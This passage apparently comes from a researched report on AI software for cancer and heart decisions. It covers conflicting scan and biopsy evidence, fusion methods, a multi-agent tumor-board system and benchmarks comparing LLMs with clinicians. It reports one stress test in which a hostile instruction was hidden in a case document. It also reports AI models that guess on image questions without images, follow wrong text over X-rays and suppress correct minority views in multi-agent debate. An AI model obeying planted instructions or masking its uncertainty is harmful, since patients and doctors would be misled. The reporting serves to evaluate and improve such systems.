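That number looks like ordinary uncertainty, because two models that each gave 0.49 on inconclusive evidence would produce the same output. In this case both models made confident predictions, and the doctor needs to know that those predictions conflict. If the software uses 0.5 as its cut-off, it will put the woman in the "no cancer" group.

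Averaging fails here because the scores measure different things. The scan score is the probability that the lesion in the breast is cancer, while the slide score is the probability that the tissue on the slide is cancer. Both can be accurate if the needle missed the lesion. Averaging also gives positive and negative biopsies the same weight, although a positive biopsy is much stronger evidence. If the scan scored 0.03 and the biopsy 0.95, the average would again be 0.49, but there would be no doubt once a pathologist confirmed the cancer on the slide.

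The gap between the two methods varies with the scan. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* divides suspicious findings into bands of above 2 to 10 percent, above 10 to 50 percent, and above 50 to below 95 percent. The first three rows below use one value from each band, and the last row repeats the example above.

| Probability of cancer from the scan | Average with a biopsy score of 0.03 | Bayes' rule after a benign biopsy |
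|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| 75% | 39% | 8% |
| 95% | 49% | 36% |

For most women a benign biopsy is very reassuring, and averaging the two scores would cause needless alarm. A substantial risk remains only at the top of the scale. A product could easily reduce the problem by showing the scores side by side and flagging any large gap between them.

### A narrow valve with a low gradient

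A single heart ultrasound can give conflicting measurements of how severe a patient's aortic stenosis is. An echocardiogram gives the area of the aortic valve's opening and the mean gradient, which is the average pressure difference across the valve. In classic severe stenosis, the area is 1.0 cm² or less and the gradient is at least 40 mmHg. Rotondo, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Unravelling the Diagnosis of Normal-Flow Low-Gradient Aortic Stenosis* that 15 to 40 percent of patients classed as severe on an echocardiogram have a small valve area but a gradient below 40 mmHg.

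A breathless patient may have an aortic valve area of 0.9 cm², which indicates severe stenosis, and a mean gradient of 30 mmHg, which indicates moderate stenosis. Guidelines recommend valve replacement for severe stenosis with symptoms, so pathway software that checks only one of these measurements will send the patient for a new valve if it checks the area but not if it checks the gradient.

A cardiologist should first rule out a measurement error. The echocardiogram doesn't measure the valve area directly. The operator measures the diameter of the channel just below the valve, and the machine calculates the area from it:

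valve area = π × (diameter / 2)² × (blood flow velocity below the valve / velocity through the valve)

The formula assumes that the channel is round, but it is usually oval, so the standard measurement underestimates its size. Squaring the diameter magnifies the error. For example, with a velocity ratio of 0.28, increasing the diameter from 2.0 cm to 2.2 cm raises the calculated valve area from 0.88 cm² to 1.06 cm², which changes the diagnosis from severe to non-severe.

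The gradient can be wrong too, because it comes out too low if the ultrasound beam isn't aligned with the jet of blood. High blood pressure during the examination can distort both measurements, so Rotondo and colleagues advise repeating the scan once the blood pressure is under control. A valve area below 1.0 cm² may also be adequate for a small person.

If the measurements are correct, doctors next check how much blood the heart is pumping. A weak heart pushes less blood through the valve, so the gradient can stay low even when the valve is badly narrowed. For these patients, doctors use a stress echocardiogram with dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart pump harder. *Categories of Aortic Stenosis* (Ho, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to read the result. If the gradient rises to 40 mmHg or more while the valve area stays at or below 1.0 cm², the stenosis is truly severe. If the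 valve opens to more than 1.0 cm² and the gradient stays below 40 mmHg, the stenosis was "pseudo-severe", meaning the heart had been too weak to push the valve open. In the original study of 24 patients, about a third had no useful response to the drug, so the test could not show whether their stenosis was truly severe.

When the heart's pumping function is normal, doctors rely more on a CT scan that measures calcium in the valve, a result that doesn't depend on blood flow. CT also shows the true shape of the channel below the valve. In studies that Rotondo and colleagues cite, combining that shape with the ultrasound velocities reclassified 35 to 52 percent of patients with normal flow and a low gradient from severe to moderate.

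Sources disagree about what calcium score counts as severe. Rotondo and colleagues give the 2025 European thresholds as above 1,200 units for women and 2,000 for men. *Cardiac CT in the Era of Precision Cardiology* cites the same guideline for 1,600 and 2,000, while Ho and colleagues give 1,600 and 3,000. A woman with a score of 1,400 would meet the threshold for severe stenosis in the first version but not in the other two. An LLM trained on review articles could have learned any of these numbers. Developers should take the thresholds from the guideline itself, ESC/EACTS (2025), which Europe's cardiology and heart surgery societies issued jointly.

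The tests used to settle a disagreement can also contradict each other. Ho and colleagues cite a study of patients with weak hearts in which 23 percent had pseudo-severe stenosis by stress echocardiogram but severe stenosis by CT. A low calcium score can mislead when scarring, rather than calcium, has narrowed the valve. *A diagnostic pitfall of CT calcium scoring* describes an 82-year-old woman with severe stenosis from rheumatic disease and an unexpectedly low score.

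Reclassifying a patient may not improve the choice of treatment. In a study of 359 patients with low-gradient stenosis who received a new valve through a catheter, doctors reclassified 35 percent from severe to moderate after combining CT with ultrasound. These patients did about as well over the next year as those still classified as severe. Because all the patients received new valves, we can't tell from the study how either group would have done without one.

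When this conflict arises, the software should propose the next test and give the reason. The conflict affects such a large share of valve patients that software that stopped every time would be of little use to a heart team. The order of checks (measurement, flow, then stress test or CT) is clear enough for developers to write as rules, though a cardiologist still has to weigh the results.

### What fusion does with a conflict

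Many research models that predict the course of a disease combine scans, slides, laboratory values and notes mathematically, a process called fusion. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) classifies fusion methods by the stage at which they combine the data.

Early fusion joins the raw or lightly processed data into one long list of numbers before the model learns anything. The model receives the suspicious scan and the benign biopsy together, so it could in principle learn what that combination means. But the combination is rare, and a training set of 1,000 biopsies might contain only a few dozen examples. Preparing the data can also erase a conflict before it reaches the model. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), a Swedish cancer study, the early-fusion version left out the written notes and averaged each patient's laboratory values over time,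 so a marker that rose sharply could have the same average as one that fell sharply.

Intermediate fusion runs each type of data through its own network, which compresses it into a set of numbers called an embedding. Another network then combines the embeddings. This can capture subtle relationships between a scan and a slide, but any conflict between the two is encoded in numbers that no doctor can interpret.

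Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each source and combines the predictions by voting, averaging or a further model. The software could display the separate predictions, but it may keep only the combined one. The late-fusion version in the Swedish study took a weighted average, giving more weight to models that had performed better in validation. *MeD-3D* (2025), which predicts whether kidney cancer will return, also tried learned weights. Weights help if one source is generally more reliable, but a fixed weight cannot account for the possibility that this woman's biopsy needle missed.

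| Method | When sources conflict | When a source is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The model sees both, but may have too few examples to learn from | Usually needs a substitute value |
| Intermediate | The conflict disappears into the embeddings | Some designs can leave the source out |
| Late | Separate scores show the conflict until the software averages them | The software can combine the remaining scores |

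Missing data cause a related problem. *PRIME* (2026) explains that many fusion models take a fixed set of inputs, and developers typically fill gaps with zeros or the average patient's values. The model then can't distinguish a patient who never had a genetic test from one with an average result. *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* (2026) describes an intermediate method, called a product of experts, that avoids this. Each available source supplies a probability distribution, and the model multiplies these together, leaving out missing sources.

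The product of experts handles missing data well but can handle conflicting sources badly. The distributions it combines are usually bell curves, and the product of bell curves is always narrower than any one of them, however far apart they are. Two sources that contradict each other therefore produce a compromise that looks more certain than either source alone.

A simpler way to fill gaps is to use another system's records. In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction* (2026), merging several sources reduced the share of patients with no recorded HER2 status by 6.9 percentage points and the share with no recorded tumor side by 11.8 points. This is worthwhile, but whoever merges the data must decide what to do when two systems record different sides for the same tumor.

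*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that larger models can make these failures harder to see. An older system would stop at a code it couldn't match, and somebody would notice. A large model may accept the same inputs and return a confident answer, even though nobody has established where the data came from or whether they are comparable. Test timing adds to the difficulty, because if doctors sequence a tumor only late in treatment, its genetic data and first scan describe different stages of the disease.

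### A system designed to defer

*TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which keeps contradictions visible until something resolves them. The preprint, posted in August, presents a group of LLM agents that propose care for patients with brain tumors. These patients have repeated MRI scans, and genetic results can change the original diagnosis, so their records often contain statements that were once correct but no longer are.

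The first agent turns the records into a timeline. For each event, it stores when it happened, when someone documented it, the source, and a link to any version that replaces it. An amended pathology report supersedes the original without deleting it. If a date is unclear, the agent records a range and flags it.

Five specialist agents then examine the case, one each for scans, tissue, genetic markers, guidelines and treatment planning. They have strict limits. The scan agent cannot recommend treatment, and the treatment agent cannot reinterpret a slide. Each agent submits individual claims instead of paragraphs, and every claim must include its sources, its confidence level, the period it covers and any facts it depends on.

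The claims go into a shared ledger, which links each claim to its evidence and to any claim that contradicts it. It also links old reports and guidelines to their replacements, and recommendations to the findings they require. The ledger rejects circular support, so an agent's guess can't be used as evidence for itself. Conflicting claims stay open until newer evidence replaces one, an agent qualifies one, or the system defers. A recommendation has only as much confidence as the least certain finding it requires.

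A critic agent then checks for a fixed list of faults, such as a stale source, a missing test, an impossible date or an overlooked reason not to give a drug. The specialist it challenges must supply new evidence, narrow the claim, lower its confidence or accept a deferral.

Each recommendation then passes through a gate that the preprint calls a safety governor, which labels it as supported, qualified, deferred or blocked. The requirements get stricter as the stakes rise. A summary needs only supporting evidence. A diagnosis also needs its contradictions resolved, and a treatment needs a current guideline, all the required findings and a monitoring plan. A final agent writes the note for the doctors and cannot override a block.

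In the HER2 case, the link between versions would direct the system to the positive FISH result if the timeline included the amended report. Without that report, the gate could still defer, but only if somebody had listed a definite HER2 result as a requirement for the treatment and the extraction step had kept the "equivocal" result.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 360 cases they had held back, drawn from public data and expert-written vignettes. They scored its proposals against a map of acceptable actions using F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong actions, where 1 is perfect. The full system scored 0.772. A version with the same agents, ledger and critic but no gate scored 0.741, and a single LLM without any of these parts scored 0.612. Harmful recommendations fell from 14.2 percent with the single LLM to 3.9 percent with the full system.

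The researchers then tampered with the cases.

| Change to the case | F1 score for actions | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 3.9% |
| Hostile instruction hidden in a document | 0.726 | 4.9% |
| Decisive finding deleted | 0.716 | 5.8% |
| One agent given a false claim | 0.697 | 6.1% |
| Conflicting note added | 0.704 | 6.7% |
| Current guideline replaced by an old one | 0.688 | 7.2% |

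Conflicting evidence produced slightly more harm than missing evidence. This is plausible because an empty field is easier to detect than a believable false note. But the confidence interval for the untampered cases alone runs from 2.4 to 5.9 percent, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance. The last row is the most worrying because an outdated guideline is an ordinary fault in a hospital.

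The system's reported deferral rate was 84.2 percent when the decisive finding was deleted, but it is unclear what that figure measures. The abstract describes it as a share of unsafe cases, while the results section describes it as a share of all cases. The comparable value for untampered cases, 0.786, appears elsewhere in the preprint as an F1 score for deferral, which is not a percentage of cases.

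Liu and colleagues report that the gate reduced harmful releases by 7.8 percentage points but increased false deferrals, meaning cases it withheld unnecessarily, by 4.3 points. If both figures are shares of all cases, the gate prevents almost two harmful recommendations for each unnecessary deferral it adds, a tradeoff most hospitals would accept.

However, the benefit may be much smaller. The 7.8 points come from switching off the gate, which raised the harmful rate from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. The preprint also describes the version that scored 0.741 as lacking only the gate, but that version's harmful rate was 6.8 percent. Compared with that version, the gate lowered the harmful rate by only 2.9 points. If the gate still caused 4.3 points of false deferrals, it would cause about three unnecessary deferrals for every two harmful recommendations it stopped. The preprint doesn't explain why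 two systems with the same description performed so differently.

These are the authors' own figures, and nobody has replicated them. The authors list affiliations in computer information engineering and vehicle engineering, but none in a hospital or medical school. They say clinical experts wrote and judged the cases, but they don't report the experts' ratings or name the LLM. The ledger and the links between versions are good ideas that a vendor could adopt now, but the figures are too weak to justify relying on the gate in patient care.

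A hospital that buys software with a similar gate will have to choose how cautious to make it, and the right setting depends on the clinical decision. An unnecessary deferral before breast surgery may delay treatment by a few days and require a phone call to the pathologist, but a long delay can be fatal for a patient with severe aortic stenosis. The software should therefore defer only when a conflict could change the next step, and it should list the conflicting documents and the test or person that could resolve the conflict. If the message is "HER2 equivocal on the first report, FISH result not found", the doctor knows which result to look for. If it is only "insufficient evidence", she has to search the whole chart.

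## Tests on simulated and recorded cases

Liu and colleagues could delete decisive findings and plant false notes in their 360 cases because no patient depended on the answers. This freedom is much of the value of a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with reference answers and a scoring rule. Researchers can test a dozen models on the same cases, retest new versions, and create a conflict that a hospital might see only a few times a year.

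A benchmark cannot show whether patients would do better with the software. Nobody acts on its recommendations, no doctor steps in to catch a mistake, and someone has usually tidied the records beforehand. The reference answer may also be wrong or only one of several reasonable plans. Poor results on prepared cases are a reason for caution about real ones, but good results justify only a further test in a hospital.

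### Recorded tumor boards

The largest collection of tumor board cases for testing such software comes from YouTube. For *OpenTumorBoard* (September 2026), Li, Ge and colleagues took 611 patient cases from 219 recorded meetings. Speech recognition software transcribed the audio and separated the voices, and an LLM identified each speaker's role, such as surgeon or radiologist. Other software cut the slides out of the video. The LLM then wrote a short summary of each case and extracted the board's conclusion.

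The summaries also had to leave out anything the board could not have known when it made its decision. For example, if the board was deciding whether to operate, a summary that mentioned what the surgeon later found would give away the answer. LLMs did this editing too, and were allowed to delete text but not add any.

In one recorded case, someone proposed a second course of radiation to a man's prostate bed, the area around the prostate. The board dropped the plan after the radiation oncologist noticed that the man had already received 71.8 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose). After 32 turns of discussion, it settled on surveillance guided by how quickly his PSA doubled. Software that missed the earlier dose could propose a dangerous treatment even if it got everything else about this man right.

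The benchmark has two tasks.

| | Specialist Turn | Board Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Answers one question that the board put to a specialist | Writes the whole discussion and its conclusion |
| Size of the test | 4,844 questions | 184 cases |
| Models tested | 9 open-weight models | The same 9, plus 5 proprietary models |
| Best score out of 5 | 3.43 | 2.78 |
| Critical errors | 5.6 to 43.5% of answers | Not measured |

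DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 3.43 on Specialist Turn, the highest of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A score of 3 means the answer pointed in the right direction but left out an important condition, reason or doubt, and a 4 means it matched the specialist's answer in substance.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a critical error, meaning a contradiction, an invented decisive fact or unsafe advice, in 5.6 percent of its answers. The test has about 26 questions per case, so if the errors were independent, about 78 percent of cases would contain at least one (1 − 0.944²⁶). Clustering in the harder cases would lower that share. The critical error rate was 2.9 percent when the model interpreted findings and 9.0 percent when it recommended treatment.

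Medical training did not help much. Three of the four models built for medicine came last, and one of them, MedReason-8B, had the 43.5 percent error rate. A hospital should not assume that a model sold as medical is safer than a general one.

On Board Simulation, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6 shared the top average score of 2.78, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 2.53. A 3 means the model kept the board's overall plan but got one substantive part wrong, and a 2 means its plan would lead to meaningfully different care. Even the best average is a poor result for recent models working from a prepared summary. Li and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on this task, so none of them has a critical-error rate.

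Some of the low scores may reflect strict marking. The judge compares the model's conclusion only with the board's and deducts marks for any decision the board did not make, even a sensible extra test. The score therefore measures agreement with one board. Studies that compare software with hospital boards' decisions have the same problem.

The judge is an LLM, and the researchers have not yet checked its scores against clinicians' scores. Three doctors reviewed the reference summaries and conclusions for 15 of the cases and gave them all the top rating, but they did not check the judge. The people who posted the public videos may have chosen instructive or unusual patients, and some models may have seen transcripts of the videos in training, which would raise those models' scores.

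### Questions about simulated meetings

*MTBBench* (2025) simulates meetings of a molecular tumor board, which uses genetic and tissue results to choose treatments. The patients are real people from research datasets. One part has 390 questions about 26 people with head and neck cancer and covers tissue images, blood tests and prognosis. The other has 183 questions about the histories of 40 cancer patients over time. All the questions are multiple choice or true/false. The model has to request files, and it loses access to them after each question unless it requests them again.

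| Task | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 42.3% | 63.2% |
| Blood tests | 61.1% | 82.8% |
| Survival and recurrence, head and neck cancer | 42.1% | 65.6% |
| Survival and similar outcomes over time | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Progression over time | 49.0% | 68.2% |
| Recurrence over time | 45.5% | 56.7% |

The researchers describe the models' predictions of recurrence and progression over time as close to chance. Weak models may not be the only reason, because a patient's file does not always contain enough information for even a tumor board to predict whether a cancer will return. The samples are also small. The margins of error on the survival and recurrence questions are about 12 to 14 percentage points either way, so most of the differences between models mean little.

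The models were more accurate when they could call specialized software to read tissue images, search the medical literature and look up drugs. The largest gain for any model was 9.0 percent on the head and neck cases and 11.2 percent on the histories over time, though most gains on the histories were modest.

According to the abstract, models also fail to reconcile conflicting evidence, but the main results report accuracy by task and the number of files each model opened, with no separate score for questions whose sources conflict. Models that opened more files were generally more accurate, except for survival and recurrence in head and neck cancer. This supports thorough retrieval but doesn't show what a model does after reading two reports that disagree.

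Newer models have overtaken all those tested in *MTBBench*, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. The scores are therefore not a sound basis for judging a product on sale today, though the questions could still be useful for testing one.

An earlier experiment did include a few contradictions. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 with a set of tools on 20 simulated patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system. The tools could measure a tumor on a scan, predict mutations from a tissue slide, and search guidelines and research papers. Experts had listed 109 points that good answers should contain. GPT-4 covered 87.2 percent of them with the tools and 30.3 percent without. Much of this gap reflects access to information, because GPT-4 on its own could not analyze the scans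 and slides, and sometimes replied that it could not solve the case.

Four experts judged 91.0 percent of the agent's 245 statements correct and 2.4 percent, or six statements, potentially harmful. The abstract wrongly describes the 91.0 percent as a share of cases. The difference between cases and statements matters for safety because the six potentially harmful statements would affect 30 percent of the 20 patients if each concerned a different patient.

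For two of the patients, the written description and the test results disagreed about the tumor's mutations. The agent pointed out the discrepancy, recommended a confirmatory genetic test, and set out the treatment options for each possible result, much as a careful oncologist would. But two cases are too few to show how reliably the agent would do this, and Ferber and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They gave the agent single slices instead of whole scans, and discarded and restarted any run in which GPT-4 refused to interpret a medical image.

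### When the image and the text disagree

Researchers can test whether a model follows the scan or the report by taking a matching pair and replacing one of them. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues did this with 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal, in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026). They asked eight models whether each patient had an abnormality. In some runs, they replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, and in others they replaced the X-ray instead.

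The table shows how often three of the models gave the original patient's diagnosis.

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% | 50% |
| Original X-ray, opposite text | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Original text, opposite X-ray | 82% | 82% | 80% |

All eight models, including two built for medicine, followed the text rather than the X-ray. When GPT-5 received the wrong text with the correct X-ray, it gave the diagnosis that matched the text in 82 percent of cases. When it received the wrong X-ray, its accuracy hardly changed. Even when the text and X-ray matched, including the X-ray did not improve its score. Telling the models to give priority to the image made no meaningful difference.

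Following the text is less foolish than it looks. GPT-5 was right 83 percent of the time from the text alone and 67 percent from the X-ray alone. If its errors on the two were independent, the text would be right in about 71 percent of ordinary disagreements:

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) = 0.274 / 0.388 ≈ 0.71

A model that reads X-rays this badly should usually rely on the text. In the experiment, however, the text was always wrong, as it would be if a clerk had filed another patient's report in the chart. In that case, relying on the text would give the wrong answer, and a doctor would be mistaken to assume that the software had checked the report against the scan.

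The experiment also allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer, so it didn't test whether a model would report the mismatch if given that option. A hospital needs to know that more than it needs to know which source the model follows. Vendors could easily repeat the test with a third answer, "the image and the report do not match", and publish how often their software gives it.

Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five invented older reports to each case, mostly about other body parts, such as a knee or wrist. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86 to 84 percent, while the accuracy of MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model, fell from 85 to 71 percent. Stronger models were much better at ignoring irrelevant text, but no better at ignoring text that contradicted the image. The study only tested whether models could classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, and the results could differ for CT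 scans or tissue slides.

A second chest X-ray benchmark, *MC-CXR* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It kept each patient's current X-ray the same and varied the reliability of the other information. When models had to answer directly, misleading text distorted their answers more than misleading images did.

Results outside medicine are more mixed. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models images with false captions, such as a dog labeled as a cat, and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. Models often favored one source whichever question they got, but some favored the image and others the caption. A bias toward text is common in the medical tests but not inevitable, so a hospital should test which source its own product favors, and repeat the test if the vendor changes the underlying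 model.

### When the image is missing

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on questions about images without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. The models still did well on three medical and three general benchmarks. In every case, their score without the images was larger than the gain from adding them. Medical benchmarks were more vulnerable than general ones to being answered without images.

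One explanation is that the questions give away their own answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for such clues in six sets of medical image questions. When they rewrote questions to remove noticeable differences in length between the answer choices, without changing the medical content, the models' accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. Removing clues in words about position lowered it by 4.77 points, and removing absolute or conspicuous wording lowered it by 3.50. They caution that the models may still sometimes use the images.

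*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. With the images removed, most models still scored well above the 20 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent, mainly because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing scan in a hospital, but a ranking by accuracy would put GPT-4o last. A benchmark for pathway software should give credit for justified refusals, because otherwise it will favor products that guess.

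These results also affect how to read the tumor board scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on Specialist Turn in OpenTumorBoard, although it received only a one-line caption in place of each slide. Its score of 3.43 reflects what a model can do with a written case and does not measure how well it reads scans. A buyer can check how much a product uses images by asking the vendor to run the same cases with the images removed. If the score barely drops, the images contribute very little.

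### Whether agents correct one another

Developers often divide the work among several agents, hoping that one will catch another's mistake, as the radiation oncologist did in the prostate case. OpenTumorBoard is a weak test of this idea because a single model writes every speaker's part. Models that wrote longer discussions tended to reach conclusions closer to the board's. The researchers take this as support for sustained discussion, but stronger models may simply write more. Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for first place while writing about a quarter as much text as Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 2.57.

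In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared six multi-agent systems with single models on medical questions, some with images. They ran the multi-agent systems 14,400 times in total. These systems sometimes scored higher than a single model, but many scored lower when the single model was already strong.

The discussion records help explain why. In 98.42 percent of runs, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. An agent that was right at the start should stay with its answer, but this repetition makes agreement among five agents much weaker evidence than five separate readings of the scan would be.

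An early mistake can spread to a whole group of agents. In one pathology case, an agent initially chose the correct answer but mistook a specimen label in the photograph for a surgical clamp. The other agents based their reasoning on this error, and all the agents agreed on a wrong answer. False or unsupported observations of this kind appeared in 16.63 percent of runs.

Assigning agents to specialties did not solve the problem. In 28.76 percent of runs, the system accepted a claim because of the agent's role, without checking it against the case. For one pelvic CT scan, two agents gave the right answer, but the system followed the agent labeled "Radiology", which was wrong. In a brain scan case, the radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but the other two agents outvoted it. Neither a majority vote nor deference to the specialist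 would have been right in both cases, so someone had to look at the scans again.

Overall, the systems suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11 percent of runs. The rate was under 4 percent when agents first combined their answers and 17 to 19 percent in the second and third rounds. More discussion may make agents more likely to adopt the majority view, but difficult cases are probably also more common in later rounds, because easy ones end early.

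The LLM that did the auditing was somewhat too strict. Medical experts rejected 48 of 200 failures it flagged, so the higher rates are probably overstated. The questions also came from exam-style benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues did not test agents that search patient records or use tools. Even so, a hospital should not treat agreement among agents as a second opinion. The display should show which agents disagreed and what evidence each one used.

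A system whose agents never debate has produced better results. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents that work separately on the notes, endoscopy images, radiology reports and blood tests, and a fifth that combines their findings. Three senior oncologists gave the system's reports an average of 4.60 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for a single model that received the same data at once.

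Under a fixed rule, this system also flags cases where endoscopy and radiology differ by more than one level on the tumor's stage, and it recommends confirmation by pathology. The researchers credit their checks with reducing unsuitable treatment proposals, but they base this on clinicians' impressions and give no counts. They also did not compare the system with and without the rule, so the improvement may come from separating the data. The rule does not flag a difference of exactly one level, which can be enough to change the treatment.

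## Comparisons with tumor boards and heart teams

Hospitals keep records of what their tumor boards and heart teams decided, so researchers can test a model on real patients' cases without putting anyone at risk. They take cases that a board or team has discussed, remove its conclusion and give the model the rest, usually as a written summary. The model recommends a treatment, often from a fixed list, and the researchers compare its recommendation with the original decision.

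The main result in these comparisons is concordance, the share of cases in which the model and the board make the same recommendation. The review *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025) reports that concordance is commonly between 70 and 90 percent across cancers.

A figure in that range means little unless we know how the researchers counted a match. A model that chooses among three broad options will agree with the board more often than one that must also name the drugs. Two studies of Watson for Oncology, an older IBM product, counted a match even if the board's choice appeared only among the options the software listed "for consideration", according to Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*. The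 mix of patients matters too, because if nearly all of them get the same treatment, a model can score well by recommending it to everyone.

Many researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers calculate chance agreement by multiplying the share of cases in which the board chose each option by the share in which the model chose it, then adding the results. For example, if the board and the model each recommend surgery for half the patients and drugs for the other half, they will agree by chance in 50 percent of cases. Observed agreement of 80 percent then gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, but the label doesn't reflect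 how serious the disagreements are.

### When most patients get the same treatment

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 cases from a South Korean tumor board for liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancers. The models were GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (all late 2025). Each had to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, active surveillance or further evaluation. The researchers sorted the board's decisions into the same five categories by the same rules, so the two sets of answers can be compared directly.

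The board chose chemotherapy in 77 cases, surgery in 25 and one of the other three options in 5. A program that always recommended chemotherapy would therefore have matched the board's choice in 72.0 percent of cases (77 / 107).

| | Agreement, first answer | Agreement, average of four attempts | Kappa, first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "chemotherapy" | 72.0% | 72.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 64.3% | 0.434 |
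| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 62.9% | 0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 72.4% | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 59.3% | 0.115 |

GPT-4o's first answers beat the one-word program by one patient, but its average over four attempts was well below the program's score. Only Gemini 3 Pro averaged higher than the program, by less than half a percentage point.

The kappa values show that the models were still more useful than the one-word program. The program's chance agreement is 72 percent (0.72 × 1), the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.434 implies a chance agreement of about 52 percent, which is lower because the model spread its answers over more categories. Although its concordance was almost the same as the program's, GPT-4o found some of the patients who needed surgery, which the program never would, and wrongly put some chemotherapy patients in other categories.

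Results by treatment were less encouraging. The models were weakest on surgery, the most important decision because surgery is often the only chance of a cure for these cancers. Their F1 scores for it ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. For chemotherapy, the best model scored 0.836, slightly below the 0.837 that the one-word program would have scored.

Jo and colleagues also gave each model every case four times, in a new chat each time. On average, Gemini 3 Pro's later answers differed from its first in 12.8 percent of cases, and GPT-4o's in 30.2 percent. The ranking of the models depended on which attempt the researchers counted. A doctor will normally ask once, so a hospital should ask a vendor for the results of each repeated attempt, not just an average or a majority vote.

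In 17 cases, the first answers of all four models differed from the board's decision. All 17 were among the 76 patients for whom surgery was at least possible, not the 31 whose tumors surgeons could not remove. The models did better when anatomy had already ruled out an operation than when the board had a real choice to make.

The researchers classified each plan by its first treatment, which also affects the results. If the board recommended an immediate operation and the model recommended chemotherapy followed by an operation, they counted a disagreement, although both plans aimed to remove the tumor. False agreement may be a worse problem. Chemotherapy to shrink a tumor before surgery and chemotherapy to slow an incurable cancer fall into the same category, so a model's plan could match the board's even if only the board's was intended to cure the patient.

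### Bowel and liver cancer

Two other studies from 2026 had patients with a wider range of treatments. Farzaliyeva and colleagues used 300 bowel cancer cases from a Turkish hospital to compare two models Google released in 2025, Gemini 2.5 and MedGemma 27B, a medical model that hospitals can run on their own computers. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, on 100 patients in Aachen, Germany. Half had bile duct cancer, and half had hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver.

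The third column below shows the concordance that a program would get by always giving the board's most common answer.

| Cancer and model | Cases | Always the most common answer | Model's agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel, Gemini 2.5 | 300 | 42% | 85% | 0.79 |
| Bowel, MedGemma 27B | 300 | 42% | 70–74% | 0.57–0.61 |
| Bile duct, GPT-5.4 | 50 | 56% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Bile duct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 56% | 56% | 0.43 |
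| Hepatocellular, GPT-5.4 | 50 | 20% | 66% | 0.60 |
| Hepatocellular, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 20% | 38% | 0.31 |

GPT-5.4's score of 66 percent on hepatocellular carcinoma is a better result than GPT-4o's 72.9 percent in the Korean study. The Aachen board divided its hepatocellular carcinoma patients among nine treatments, none used for more than a fifth of cases, so a model could not score well by recommending the same treatment for most patients.

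Gemini 2.5 has the best figures in the table, but the researchers gave it the full bowel cancer guidelines of the US National Cancer Institute. They gave MedGemma no guidelines because their own computers could not handle such a long text. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap is due to the model rather than the guidelines.

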